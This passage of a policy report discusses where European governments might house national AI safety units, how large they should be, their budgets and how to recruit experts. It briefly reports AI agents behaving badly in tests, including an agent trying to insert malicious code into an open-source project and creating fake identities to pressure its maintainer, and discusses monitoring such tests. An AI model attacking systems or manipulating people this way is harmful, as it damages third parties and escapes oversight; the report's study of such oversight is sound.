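INESIA's members also fund and start their own work. La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reports that in August 2026 ANSSI, which was receiving many requests to assess products containing AI, invited bids for an outside review of its approach to future evaluations under SEPIA. In October, Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, which LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) describes as a scientific roadmap. Both are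 useful, and neither required a new institution. The arrangement would be weaker in an emergency, such as the sudden appearance of a model like Mythos. ANSSI could assess the cyber risk, but if the prime minister wanted one paper that also covered biological risk, somebody at the SGDSN would have to assemble it from bodies with their own chiefs and deadlines. A country copying INESIA should name that person in advance and give them the right to call on each member's staff.

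### Germany: two agencies and an open second phase

Germany also began with existing bodies, but it describes them as the core of a future institute. On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council decided to create the institute. By early August a small team from the cybersecurity agency BSI and the network regulator Bundesnetzagentur was at work, and on 31 August, twelve weeks after the decision, the digital and interior ministries announced the start of AISI Deutschland in Berlin. A new company or agency would probably have taken longer to set up.

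The BSI covers security and the Bundesnetzagentur covers safety. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) adds that they jointly examine leading models, paying attention to cyber risks and increasingly to loss of control. When OpenAI's test model attacked Hugging Face in July, the BSI investigated, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*. This was reasonable because the incident was an intrusion. A case in which an agent deceived its operator without breaking into anything would be harder to assign, so the institute ought to decide in advance which agency writes the first assessment.

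Responsibility is also split between ministries. Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026) explains that the "virtual" core makes both the digital ministry and the interior ministry responsible for the institute. Bitkom had proposed attaching it to the digital ministry and involving the Chancellery and the interior and defence ministries, with one ministry clearly in the lead so that the institute could decide quickly. Bitkom is probably right about the need for a clear lead. Two ministries can run a small core while they agree, but they will find it harder to settle who pays for new posts or who approves an alarming report.

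The government's preference for existing bodies goes beyond the institute. In a March 2026 speech on the AI Act, reprinted in the Bundesregierung's *zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI* (2026), the digital minister said Germany was deliberately creating no new "super-authority" for AI. Researchers at the AI centre DFKI, the security centre CISPA and two universities also worried about fragmentation. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* describes their concept for a German institute as a "roof with interfaces" to developers, industry, science, standards bodies, the two agencies and politics. This would be wider than the present nucleus, which contains no research institute.

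The ministries have announced a larger second phase to follow the nucleus, but in July the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the long-term legal structure, and in October it said only that the build-up would be gradual. Temporary arrangements can last a long time, because each agency gets used to its share and no one is responsible for replacing the arrangement. A state that starts with a nucleus should set a date for choosing the permanent host.

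### The United Kingdom: a start-up inside a ministry

The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Bitkom describes it as a kind of high-performance technology start-up inside government. According to Bitkom, it recruited researchers from leading AI companies in its first eleven weeks, and other ministries now regularly ask it for advice. A body outside government would have found it harder to become an adviser to those ministries.

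It helps that the institute is clearly separate from enforcement. In April 2026, a British minister told parliament that the government wanted regulators to deal with most AI systems at the point of use, while the institute's role was to build evidence on the risks and inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An EU government that copies this arrangement has to check whether its digital ministry also oversees the regulator that enforces the AI Act, because the unit and the enforcers would then share a minister.

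The British model also depends on ministers not interfering with the team. The department can change the institute's priorities without reorganising it. This makes it easy to update old priorities, but the department could also use it to steer the institute away from work that produces embarrassing findings. A mandate that gives the unit publication rights and requires ministers to reply in writing is therefore most important when the unit sits inside a ministry.

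### When the host is a regulator

The objection to the German nucleus is that both of its agencies have enforcement powers. Pralle and colleagues describe a company that lets the institute test an unreleased model, in which the testers find a serious weakness. The Bundesnetzagentur cannot itself enforce the AI Act's rules for models, but it can ask the European Commission to use its powers over the developer where this is necessary for the agency's own market surveillance. The voluntary test may therefore lead to a case against the company.

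The BSI is not neutral either. It has its own powers in information security, and the German law that applies the AI Act commits it to work with the market surveillance authorities. In its comments on the draft, BSI (2026) called its cooperation with the Bundesnetzagentur the core of the bill. Its president, Claudia Plattner, has since criticised all the large AI developers for paying too little attention to security and called for binding rules and a body to check compliance, according to Presse Augsburg's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit*. She may well be right, but a developer's lawyer who reads this will hesitate to send her agency an unreleased model.

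It is uncertain how much difference the powers make in practice. Anthropic talked to the BSI about Mythos in April despite the BSI's powers, though according to mobiFlip the BSI had still not tested the model six months later. But the British institute, which has no such powers, reportedly did not get access to Mythos 5.1. Access evidently also depends on other things, such as the tester's skill and American policy. These cases do not establish that developers avoid regulators, though the argument is plausible.

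Pralle and colleagues' remedy is to pass on only findings that name no developer. This is worth adopting because it takes little effort, but leaving out the name doesn't always conceal the developer. In April 2026, telling the Bundesnetzagentur that "a model can now take over a simulated company network" would have identified Anthropic, because only its model had done so. The unit would have to describe the capability in broader terms or wait until several models had it, and waiting is a poor choice because it would delay the patching of networks.

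Removing names also achieves little if the same people test models and enforce the rules, because an official who has tested a model cannot forget the result when handling a case about its developer. If a regulator hosts the unit, the unit needs its own staff, its own file storage and a head who alone decides what information leaves the team. The agency's president should not see developers' confidential results, because the president also directs the enforcers. Staff who leave the unit could wait a fixed period, perhaps a year, before working on cases involving developers whose models they tested.

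A regulator should still be able to investigate using its ordinary powers, such as requesting documents from a company and testing released products. But it should not get its evidence through the unit, unless the mandate's narrow exception for serious and imminent harm applies.

### The German argument for a state-owned company

Bitkom favours a GmbH, a German limited company, wholly owned by the federal government, as do Pralle and colleagues. The task would remain a state responsibility, but the organisation carrying it out would take a private legal form. Their model is SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk innovation, which is also a federally owned GmbH. SPRIND has to recruit and spend quickly in competition with private firms, as a frontier AI institute would.

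The company form itself brings some advantages. A GmbH is not bound by public-sector collective pay agreements in the same way as a federal authority. The government can write articles of association that fit the institute instead of adapting an existing agency's rules. As sole shareholder, the government appoints the director, can issue instructions and has extensive rights to information, so the company remains accountable.

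A limited liability company caps, in principle, what the federal budget can lose. This matters even for an advisory body, because testing can do damage. In July 2026, according to Wählisch, an agent that the British institute was evaluating tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Still, a government would find it awkward to refuse compensation to people harmed by its own institute on the grounds that the company had run out of money.

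The most important freedoms, such as paying above civil service rates, require a statute. German law forbids bodies with federal funding to pay staff more than comparable federal employees, and this applies to a company too unless it obtains an exemption, as SPRIND did. Under Bitkom's plan, a cabinet decision would found the company quickly, and a law would then provide the pay exemption and, in the medium term, access to classified material. Until that law passed, the company could not pay more than the civil service or access classified material, so founding it early would mainly be useful for appointing a director and preparing contracts.

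The law can also give a body more freedom over its budget. Germany's Federal Budget Code allows the government to let a body manage certain funds itself, so that it can carry them into the next year and move them between approved purposes. The SPRIND Act applies this to 30 percent of the company's annual federal allocation. An institute with €20 million a year might set aside €4 million to test a model due in November, and the developer might then postpone the release to February. Under ordinary annual budgeting, the institute may lose the money at the end of December, but a rule like SPRIND's would let it carry over up to €6 million and run the tests in February.

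But Germany has given the same budget instrument to research institutions outside the universities, so a body does not have to be a GmbH to carry unspent money into the next year. Pralle and colleagues acknowledge that the advantages depend on the enabling law and the articles of association, and they leave open whether an institute under public law could get comparable arrangements. The British institute, Bitkom's preferred example of an agile institute with competitive salaries, is a team inside a ministry. This suggests that a public-law institute could get them, at least where the law on public pay allows it.

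Setting the unit up as a company does not protect it from politics either, because a shareholder that can issue instructions can tell the director to drop a line of research or withhold a finding. To prevent this, the articles of association or the statute would have to bar instructions on the content and publication of assessments. A statute is the stronger safeguard, because a minister would need parliament to change it.

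The advantages of a GmbH therefore come mostly from having a law like the SPRIND Act. A company backed by such a law is a good option for Germany, which wants internationally known experts and perhaps a large laboratory. A smaller country should first ask its finance ministry whether an existing agency can have the same exemptions. If so, setting up a company for ten people would mainly add accounts, audits and a board.

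### Berlin, Saarbrücken or Munich

German politicians argued more publicly about the institute's city than about its legal form. Saarland wanted it in Saarbrücken, which has the DFKI, CISPA and branch offices of both agencies in the nucleus, and offered to pay the rent for a time. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and others proposed Darmstadt, Dresden or Bonn. The digital ministry, the interior ministry and the Chancellery chose Berlin, probably to keep it close to the government's work, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bundesregierung siedelt KI-Sicherheitsinstitut in Berlin an* (2026). The location for the second phase appears undecided, and Saarland intends to try again.

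A unit whose main job is advice should be in the capital. Its staff need to attend meetings at short notice, some about classified material, and Germany moved its foreign intelligence service from Pullach to Berlin for similar reasons. The unit can work with Saarbrücken's researchers from Berlin, although a laboratory would benefit from being near them. Regional development is a legitimate aim, but a government can pursue it with institutions whose staff ministers do not need to see every week.

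### A worked example

A state of ten million people might have an excellent cybersecurity agency, with cleared staff and experienced security researchers, but hardly any AI specialists in its universities and public institutes. That would change two ratings in the table above. For technical colleagues, the research institute would drop from 2 to 0 and the network from 2 to 1, because the agency would be the network's only strong member.

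The government now has to decide which criteria matter most. If it fears an attack on its hospitals this winter, it might give triple weight to speed and to the handling of classified material, and single weight to everything else. The cybersecurity agency then scores 6 points on each of those two criteria and 5 on the rest combined, for a total of 17. If the government mainly wants to test unreleased models with specialists hired from abroad, it might instead give triple weight to the absence of enforcement powers and to freedom over pay and budget, and single weight to everything else.

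| Host | Priority on secrets and speed | Priority on developers' trust and pay |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of government or security secretariat | 13 | 11 |
| Digital ministry | 11 | 11 |
| Cybersecurity agency | **17** | 11 |
| Market surveillance authority | 12 | 6 |
| Public research or metrology institute | 8 | 12 |
| State-owned company | 6 | **14** |
| Network of existing bodies | 13 | 9 |

The cybersecurity agency scores clearly highest when secrets and speed matter most. The company leads when developers' trust and pay matter most, but only if parliament grants the exemptions in its statute. Without them, its rating for pay and budget falls from 2 to 1 and its total from 14 to 11, which puts the research institute ahead with 12. The institute would still be a weak choice in this country, because it has almost no one who understands frontier models. With a strong research base, it would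 have scored 14.

The ratings are rough, so differences of one or two points mean little. The agency scores eleven points higher than the company when secrets and speed are given the most weight, and three points lower when trust and pay are. The case for the agency is stronger, but the result depends on these priorities, so the government has to decide what the unit is for before it debates the host.

 

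This country would do best to place the unit in its cybersecurity agency at first, with a separate team, separate files and a head who can brief the prime minister directly. The government can move the unit later if the agency proves to be the obstacle, either because developers cite its powers as their reason for refusing access or because good candidates turn down jobs over the salary. The head of the unit should record both kinds of refusal from the first month, so that the government has evidence when it reviews the choice of host.

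## Deciding the size of the team and its budget

Once a government has chosen a host, it must decide how many people the host should hire. About five people can follow frontier AI, write a situational assessment every three months and answer urgent questions on time. A unit that also runs some of its own tests needs about twelve, and one that does original research needs forty or more. These are estimates, because nobody appears to have published a minimum size for a Member State's unit.

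The German proposals use the British institute's budget as their benchmark, and CFG wants governments to hire experts at close to industry pay but gives no number. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, comes closest to publishing a minimum. It wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, which it calls a "minimum bar". It argues for this size because CAISI might have to recognise when AI systems have begun to automate AI research, and then manage a national response. The think tank considers CAISI's autonomy and its direct line to a senior official more important than its size.

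The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes 80 to 150 technical staff for an enlarged CAISI. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, then $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

Neither proposal is much of a guide to what a Czech or Portuguese unit needs. The American centre would warn the president directly about AI threats and place its own staff inside frontier developers, but most Member States have no frontier developer.

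### Counting the work

A better way to estimate the team's size is to add up the days its tasks will take. The table below does this for the model mandate given earlier. The day counts are rough guesses, which any government should replace with its own.

| Task | Working days a year |
|---|---|
| Following model releases and reading other institutes' evaluations | 200 |
| Four situational assessments, 60 days each | 240 |
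| Twenty urgent questions, 10 days each | 200 |
| Contacts with agencies, developers, the EU AI Office and foreign institutes | 150 |
| Management | 100 |
| **Following and interpreting others' evidence** | **890** |
| Four rounds of tests, 90 days each | 360 |
| Building and maintaining the tests and the computers they run on | 400 |
| Cyber and biology specialists who design tests and interpret results | 400 |
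| **The same, with some tests of the unit's own** | **2,050** |

One person supplies about 200 working days a year after leave, illness and training. If one in five staff leave each year, on average halfway through, and the host does not replace them before the year ends, each post supplies an average of about 180 days. At that rate, 890 days of work require about five posts, and 2,050 days require between eleven and twelve.

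International contacts take more time than one might expect. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) warns that international collaboration requires staff time and capacity from every partner, and possibly money. A unit that joins every working group will have fewer staff available to write assessments.

Urgent questions also tend to come at the same time. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. During an event like this, every ministry would want an answer from the unit, and a team of five would have to stop all its other work.

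Three people supply about 540 working days a year, enough for two assessments and ten urgent questions if the host takes over most of the management. A very small state could reasonably settle for this, together with a share in a joint testing team. With fewer than three people, the unit amounts to an adviser and a deputy, and the government should not promise its ministers a regular report.

Original research needs a larger team, so that some researchers can spend months on one problem while others answer ministers' questions. The UK's AI Security Institute had, by its own account, more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. By then it had published its first technical blog post and released its testing platform, Inspect, as open-source software. The Federation of American Scientists suggests giving 25 to 35 percent of posts to policy and support, so a unit with 30 researchers would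 need a total staff of 40 to 46.

### Watching the tests

Testing AI agents adds work that is easy to leave out of such a count. During the British institute's tests in July, an agent attacked an open-source project. The institute had deliberately given it internet access and was not actively monitoring it. The agent also created fake identities to put pressure on the project's maintainer, as Wählisch recounts. He recommends continuous monitoring and strict controls on external access for the German institute.

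A year has 8,760 hours, and one staff member works about 1,350 of them (180 days of seven and a half hours). Having one person supervise agent tests day and night would therefore take between six and seven people, more than half of a twelve-person unit. A unit of that size should test agents only during office hours, on computers with no internet connection, and stop every test automatically in the evening. It should leave tests that run for days or need the open internet to a larger institute.

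### What departures do to a small team

Suppose a unit assigns one person to each of six functions: tracking and forecasting, model testing, cyber, biology, economic and social effects, and liaison and management. If each person has a 20 percent chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that all six stay is 0.8⁶, or 26 percent. The unit therefore has a 74 percent chance of losing at least one function during the year. If the biologist leaves, the unit can no longer tell the health minister whether a new model makes it easier to produce a pathogen.

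If each function has two people, and each person has a 20 percent chance of leaving in a given year, a function has a 4 percent chance of losing both (0.2 × 0.2). The chance that at least one of the six functions loses both is 22 percent (1 − 0.96⁶). The unit should still expect two or three of its twelve people to leave every year.

The calculation assumes that the host replaces nobody within the year. This is only slightly pessimistic, given how long security clearances take. With the same twelve posts, the risk falls from 22 to about 17 percent if the host fills each vacancy within six months, and to about 11 percent if it does so within three.

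The other assumption, that people decide independently whether to leave, is probably too optimistic. Colleagues follow a respected head to a new employer, or a developer opens an office in the capital and hires several people at once. If the two people in each function always left together, the risk would be 74 percent, the same as with one person per function. The true figure lies between 22 and 74 percent, and recruiting both cyber specialists from the same research group raises it.

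The second person can work part-time. A university biologist contracted for one day a week knows the unit's files and can still advise a minister after the full-time biologist leaves, though the unit then has only a fifth of a full-time biologist's hours. If part-time experts are no more likely to leave than anyone else, the risk stays at 22 percent.

A unit without regulatory powers should have its own part-time experts under contract rather than rely on the EU's scientific panel. The Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the panel for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), but such a unit could probably reach them only through the market surveillance authority.

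Staff can also cover for each other. Suppose six people work in three pairs, and both members of each pair can do the same two functions. The chance that both members of at least one pair leave is 1 − 0.96³, or about 12 percent, which is lower than for twelve people in six pairs because there are fewer pairs to lose. But losing a pair removes two functions at once, and six people supply only about 1,080 of the 2,050 days of work. Some subjects also take too long for a colleague to learn. A model tester can pick up enough cybersecurity, and a forecaster enough labour economics, but neither can become a virologist in a few months.

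A five-person unit cannot assign two people to each subject, so its members have to be able to cover for one another. The head can check whether they do by looking at who wrote the last four assessments. If the same person wrote every passage on biology, or if papers are late whenever a particular person is on holiday, nobody is covering for that person in practice. Sharing a post with a neighbouring state can also help, provided the two governments agree which of them may call on the expert first.

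### A budget for twelve posts

Pay is the largest item and the hardest to estimate. Neither Bitkom nor Pralle and colleagues give salary figures. The salaries below are therefore assumptions, and national pay law may not allow them. The other prices in this illustrative budget are also assumptions. GPUs are the chips that run AI models.

| Item | Assumption | Euros a year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Four senior technical staff at €190,000, five specialists at €130,000 and three analysts at €90,000, including employer's contributions | 1,680,000 |
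| Part-time experts | 100 days at €1,000 | 100,000 |
| Use of developers' released models | Four rounds of tests at €50,000, plus €50,000 for everyday use | 250,000 |
| Computing | 16 rented GPUs for half the year, at €3 an hour each | 210,000 |
| Secure rooms and computers | A share of the host's costs | 300,000 |
| Travel | 60 trips at about €1,300 | 80,000 |
| Host's services | 15 percent of staff costs, for payroll, legal advice and purchasing | 250,000 |
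| Reserve | 10 percent of the above | 290,000 |
| **Total** | | **3,160,000** |

The budget needs a separate line for the host's services because none of the unit's twelve staff does support work. The Federation of American Scientists proposes giving 15 to 20 percent of posts to support, which is about two people in a unit of twelve. If the host does not provide them, the testers will have to spend time on administrative tasks such as purchase orders.

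The total of €3.2 million for twelve posts comes to about €263,000 per post. Bitkom puts the British institute at over 250 staff and over €76 million a year, or roughly €304,000 per employee. Twelve posts at that rate would cost €3.6 million. This is only a rough check, because the British figure leaves out some of the computing power the institute uses through its priority access to state machines. The institute also funds outside researchers, and the AI Security Institute reports more than £15 million in such grants. The Institute for Progress's plan works out at about $457,000 per post, so €3.2 million would seem modest to an American reader.

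Higher pay could easily push the team over this budget. If the average cost of an employee were €250,000 instead of €140,000, the total would rise to about €4.8 million. Pralle and colleagues cite an industry report that found pay for AI safety and alignment specialists has risen by 45 percent since 2023. Another rise of that size would increase staff costs from €1.7 million to €2.4 million. If pay keeps rising, a budget fixed in euros for several years will gradually support fewer staff.

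The computing budget is small because the unit would run only open-weight models itself and would test others through the developers' services. Evaluations that need a developer's secret model files are far more expensive. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate of 128 to 512 GPUs for this, in a facility that could withstand attacks by foreign states. At €3 an hour each, 128 GPUs running all year would cost €3.4 million, which is more than the unit's entire budget and doesn't include securing the facility.

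On similar assumptions, a five-person unit that only follows and interprets others' evidence costs about €1.2 million a year. A research institute of 40 to 46 people would cost €12 million to €14 million at the British rate per employee.

### What existing bodies cost

The British institute is by far the best-funded of its kind. It received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million. The British effort also extends to the ministry around the institute. Negele and colleagues report an informed estimate that at least 300 people across the two follow frontier AI and work on AI policy.

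Britain also pays for some of the six functions elsewhere. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists £165 million for a biosecurity initiative and £23 million for an AI Economics Institute. The £23 million may overlap with the Treasury's £10 million a year.

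Australia has tried to do a lot with much less. hey.paris, a personal blog, criticises the broad remit of its A$29.9 million institute and argues that the country must choose between a research organisation and a policy shop, and fund it accordingly. Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion piece, proposes solving the problem with up to A$100 million a year, but narrowing the remit would cost less.

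In the table, a dash means that the sources named give no figure.

| Body | Staff | Money | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 250 | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million promised in October | 2026 | Bitkom; Mint; The Straits Times |
| EU AI Office | – | €46 million starting budget | 2025 | Negele and colleagues |
| US CAISI | – | $10 million a year | September 2026 | Mint |
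| Australian institute | – | A$29.9 million | Before its opening in 2026 | hey.paris |
| French institute (INESIA) | Drawn from four existing bodies | – | 2026 | Wählisch |
| German institute | Drawn from two existing agencies | No concrete long-term plans | October 2026 | Deutscher Bundestag |
| Proposals for Germany | – | €60 million to at least €75 million a year | 2026 | Pralle and colleagues |
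| Institute for Progress's plan for CAISI | 184 | At least $84 million a year | 2026 | Institute for Progress |

CAISI is probably the most useful comparison for a smaller country. At the Institute for Progress's cost per post, $10 million a year would pay for about 22 people. The Federation of American Scientists says that the centre has consistently produced rigorous evaluations and earned credibility with industry. Its memo argues for giving CAISI much more money, so it may overstate both the centre's achievements and its lack of funds. Still, the case suggests that good testing does not require 250 people. A European unit of 22 could not count on the same results, because CAISI has the American government's backing when it asks a developer for access.

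Funding does not guarantee that a unit can hire staff, either. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the office's recruiting trouble to low pay and slow procedures. When the article appeared, the office had well over 100 responsibilities but had not yet hired a head for its safety unit.

### Why the British budget is the wrong yardstick

Bitkom wants Germany to spend at the British level, starting with at least €100 million for the first two years. This is defensible for a country of Germany's size and ambitions but makes little sense for a small state. Britain spends about €1.10 per resident a year on its institute. At the same rate, a country of ten million people would spend €11 million a year and Estonia about €1.5 million, which is enough for a unit of five or six people.

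Testing a model costs Estonia as much as it costs Britain, so Estonia does better to use published results and free tools such as Inspect. It can then spend its money on a few people who know its public services well.

A small unit cannot test several new models in the same week or build a new kind of evaluation from scratch. It also has little to offer a developer in return for early access, since a team of twelve can match the British institute's competence in one or two subjects at most. It could recheck a few of the institute's results for mistakes, but it could not replace the institute if it stopped publishing.

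A unit with fewer than about twelve people cannot run its own tests and has to accept foreign results largely on trust. With fewer than five, it also misses its deadlines. A government that can afford only three people should change the mandate to fit them, because if the unit doesn't deliver what its mandate requires, the cabinet will stop reading its work within a year.

### Hiring in stages

The unit can start work with four people, and the host should not wait for twelve. The four are the head and three people who already have clearances, on loan from the host and other agencies. After three months they can answer urgent questions and deliver a first, short assessment based on other institutes' results. By then they should also know whom to call about hospital networks, the power grid or dangerous pathogens.

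After six months, seven people can keep the quarterly assessments on schedule. The testers can repeat a published evaluation on a released model, which teaches them the tools and shows whether they get the same result. New recruits without a security clearance can do all of this using public material.

After twelve months, with all twelve posts filled, the unit can run tests that no foreign institute has reason to run, such as checking whether a new model can break into an isolated copy of the software that the country's hospitals use. Some security clearances will still be pending, so some of the staff on loan should stay beyond the first year.

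A small state should develop its capacity to advise government first, because it can use other institutes' test results from the start but is unlikely to find advisers elsewhere who know its hospitals. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a different order for CAISI, with core evaluations developed before full capacity for emergencies. That order suits a country whose own institute has to produce the evidence.

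If the unit averages ten people in the second half of the year, staged hiring saves about €0.6 million in first-year staff costs, which the government can spend on secure rooms and computers. If the unit has done no assessments after six months and its head is still drafting job descriptions, the host is building the organisation before starting the work.

### Releasing money as experts arrive

Bitkom proposes releasing the German institute's money in steps, and only as it hires top people with a technical and scientific reputation. This would reduce the risk that a new body with €50 million to spend by December fills its posts with whoever is available. Mediocre early hires make it harder to recruit good people later.

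If the budget depends on recruiting top staff first, the head of the unit cannot promise good candidates the computing power, colleagues and job security they will ask about before signing. The British institute had £100 million before it assembled its first team. If the finance ministry decides who counts as top staff, it can also save money by approving few candidates. A test based on reputation may favour a famous researcher over a less known security engineer who can explain a result to a minister, although a small unit usually needs the engineer more.

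A government can keep the useful part of the idea by guaranteeing a base budget and making only the growth conditional. In the example, it would guarantee the €1.2 million for a five-person unit for three years. It would release the remaining €2 million or so in two steps, each after the head has found suitable people for the next posts and two or three outside experts have confirmed within a month that they are qualified. The government could then offer staff contracts that do not depend on later hiring.

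Funding for the last posts should depend on more than hiring. Wählisch would judge an institute by whether its work led a company to change a model, helped an authority prevent an incident or improved the defences of critical infrastructure, and not by how many researchers it employs. The finance ministry could therefore ask the people who read the unit's assessments to name one decision they made differently because of them, since more testers will not help if no reader can name one.

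## Recruiting and keeping technical experts

A unit needs people who can test a model and people who can explain the result to a minister, and few candidates can do both. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for about 40 contract staff to enforce the AI Act, lists ten kinds of technology specialist. Several would suit a national unit, such as model evaluators, security researchers, specialists in biological risk and forecasters. Compliance auditors would be a poor fit because the unit has no enforcement role. The unit also needs officials who know how ministries make decisions.

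The table illustrates what each might do in a week without an urgent question.

| Role | A typical week |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineer | Runs a published test on a new model, then reads the logs to see whether the model failed or the test did |
| Domain scientist, such as a virologist | Judges whether a model's answers would really help an attacker, and spends a day with the public health laboratory |
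| Forecaster | Updates the estimate of how fast capabilities are growing, and scores last year's predictions |
| Economist | Compares what models can now do with the daily tasks of one occupation, such as tax clerks |
| Official | Finds out what the interior ministry must decide next month, and cuts a ten-page result to one page |

A small unit can share an economist with the finance ministry, but it should have its own official from the start, because engineers rarely know the deadlines for cabinet papers. Even a good result can't inform a paper if it arrives a week after the deadline.

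### Hiring the technical lead first

Bitkom wants Germany to start by hiring a technical lead with an international reputation, who would then build the founding team. Strong researchers choose jobs based on their colleagues as much as their employer, so a respected lead can help attract them. A lead can also distinguish candidates who are good at evaluating AI from those who only talk about it well, which a panel of officials usually cannot do.

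Bitkom cites the British experience as evidence. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the British institute's predecessor, described its first eleven weeks. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, the ministry employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to join. By September the team had 50 years of combined experience and included researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft and several non-profit organisations. Yarin Gal, who led a machine-learning group at Oxford, agreed to become research director and kept his university post. Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, became director and led the civil service team.

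This account does not show that the technical lead came first. The taskforce already had other researchers when it announced in September that Gal "will join". Years of experience also make the team look good without measuring the quality of its work. The account better supports the lesson that a team can hire quickly if researchers trust its leaders, an experienced official handles the bureaucracy and the prime minister supports it. Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister, who, according to Bitkom, personally helped to recruit the first leading researchers.

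The EU AI Office did the opposite, though not by choice, starting work in June 2024 without a head of its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser (Agence Europe, *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office*, 2024). The safety unit got its head only 18 months later (Bertuzzi, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, 2025), and the adviser's post was still vacant then. The Commission had first looked for an adviser inside the EU institutions and found nobody suitable (MLex, *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*). It eventually chose an Oxford professor (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*).

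Even so, the safety unit hired good people while it had no head. Transformer reported that the hires included a researcher from Oxford and RAND, one recruit from Google and another from the British institute. Hiring without a lead is therefore harder but not impossible. A small state should look for its lead first, and let an acting head start work with borrowed staff during the search. Someone who has run serious evaluations, and whom two or three good engineers would follow into government, can lead a team of twelve without being famous.

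### Pay scales

The British taskforce's hardest task was persuading leading researchers to join the government, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. The taskforce attributed this to soaring pay in industry, but also to the prestige of the leading AI companies and how much researchers learn there.

Governments cannot match the pay at top AI companies. Transformer found AI Office salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at those companies can easily earn seven figures. Pay at the office also rises little with experience. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*, which summarised a 2024 call, a specialist who moved to Brussels with a partner would take home about €4,180 a month with two years' experience and about €4,670 with more than five, a difference of only 12 percent. These salaries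 may attract graduates but probably won't attract an engineer with ten years' experience and a mortgage.

The most useful change is therefore to raise pay for the few senior posts rather than give everyone a little more. The unit can also offer things that cost less, such as the right to publish, enough computing power and a day a week at a university. Even Bitkom, which wants an exemption from the pay rules, expects the mission, the freedom to work quickly and the quality of colleagues to attract top people more than salary does.

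### The German ban on better pay

In Germany, a ban on paying staff more than comparable federal employees earn can block higher salary offers to technical experts. The federal budget law, the *Haushaltsgesetz 2026* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), makes the ban a condition of institutional funding for bodies outside the federal administration. The ban covers other working conditions as well as pay, and applies to bodies funded mainly by public project grants too.

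Suppose such an institute wants to offer a security researcher €130,000 when a comparable federal employee earns €90,000. If the institute receives institutional funding, it needs an exception from the finance ministry, which can grant one only for compelling reasons. The researcher may take another job before the ministry replies.

SPRIND, Germany's federal innovation agency, can allow higher pay for its employees and managers without asking for approval, under section 5 of the *SPRIND-Freiheitsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2023). It still needs compelling reasons, and the federal audit office can examine its spending afterwards. Pralle and colleagues explain that parliament wanted SPRIND to be able to sign binding contracts quickly in fields where employers compete hard for staff.

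A similar clause would not help Germany's present AI institute, because its staff work for two federal authorities and ordinary public pay rules apply to them. The budget law permits special allowances for civil servants, but caps them at 0.1 percent of the money planned for civil servants' pay in each budget chapter. An agency with €50 million planned for civil servants' pay could spend €50,000 on allowances, which might be enough to keep two or three people.

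German scientific institutions can also get round the ban by paying researchers more with money that does not come, directly or indirectly, from German public funds. A charitable foundation could top up a salary, for example, but a unit that advises on AI companies should refuse top-ups from a foundation funded by one of them.

### Contracts and secondments

Hiring routes in France and the Netherlands give a unit more freedom over whom it hires and for how long, though less over pay. French ministries can hire contract staff for work that requires specialised or new technical skills. Each contract can last up to three years and the total up to six, after which the ministry can keep the person only on a permanent contract. French academics can also work for another body through *délégation*, without giving up their university post.

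Dutch ministries can take academics on secondment while the university remains their employer. Dutch foundations can also fund special professorships, which are usually part-time. An expert employed by the unit could hold one and continue to teach, which would make a government job less risky for an academic career.

In Germany, an authority that lends an employee to another can keep paying the salary for up to three years without asking the finance ministry. This is convenient for the unit, but the lender loses a specialist and gets no money to replace them, so it may offer whoever it can most easily spare. The unit's head should therefore interview people offered on loan as carefully as any other candidate.

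Units can also second staff from outside government. The British taskforce borrowed both founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to develop tests of AI's social effects. But borrowed staff take their knowledge with them when they leave. If more than about half the team is on loan after the first year, the unit will have to rebuild its team every two or three years.

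### Slow procedures, clearances and nationality

Employers that hire slowly often lose good candidates. The AI Office's 2024 call closed in March, and applicants could expect interviews between late spring and autumn. Transformer reports that some took other jobs while they waited. Under the 2026 call, the Commission keeps applications in a database and consults it whenever a post becomes vacant. Candidates may then have to sit a multiple-choice test before an interview.

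A national unit can recruit better by agreeing pay bands with the finance ministry before it advertises. It can then give candidates a short practical task, such as finding the flaw in a published evaluation, and let the unit's lead and one senior official decide whom to hire. Four to six weeks from application to offer is a reasonable target.

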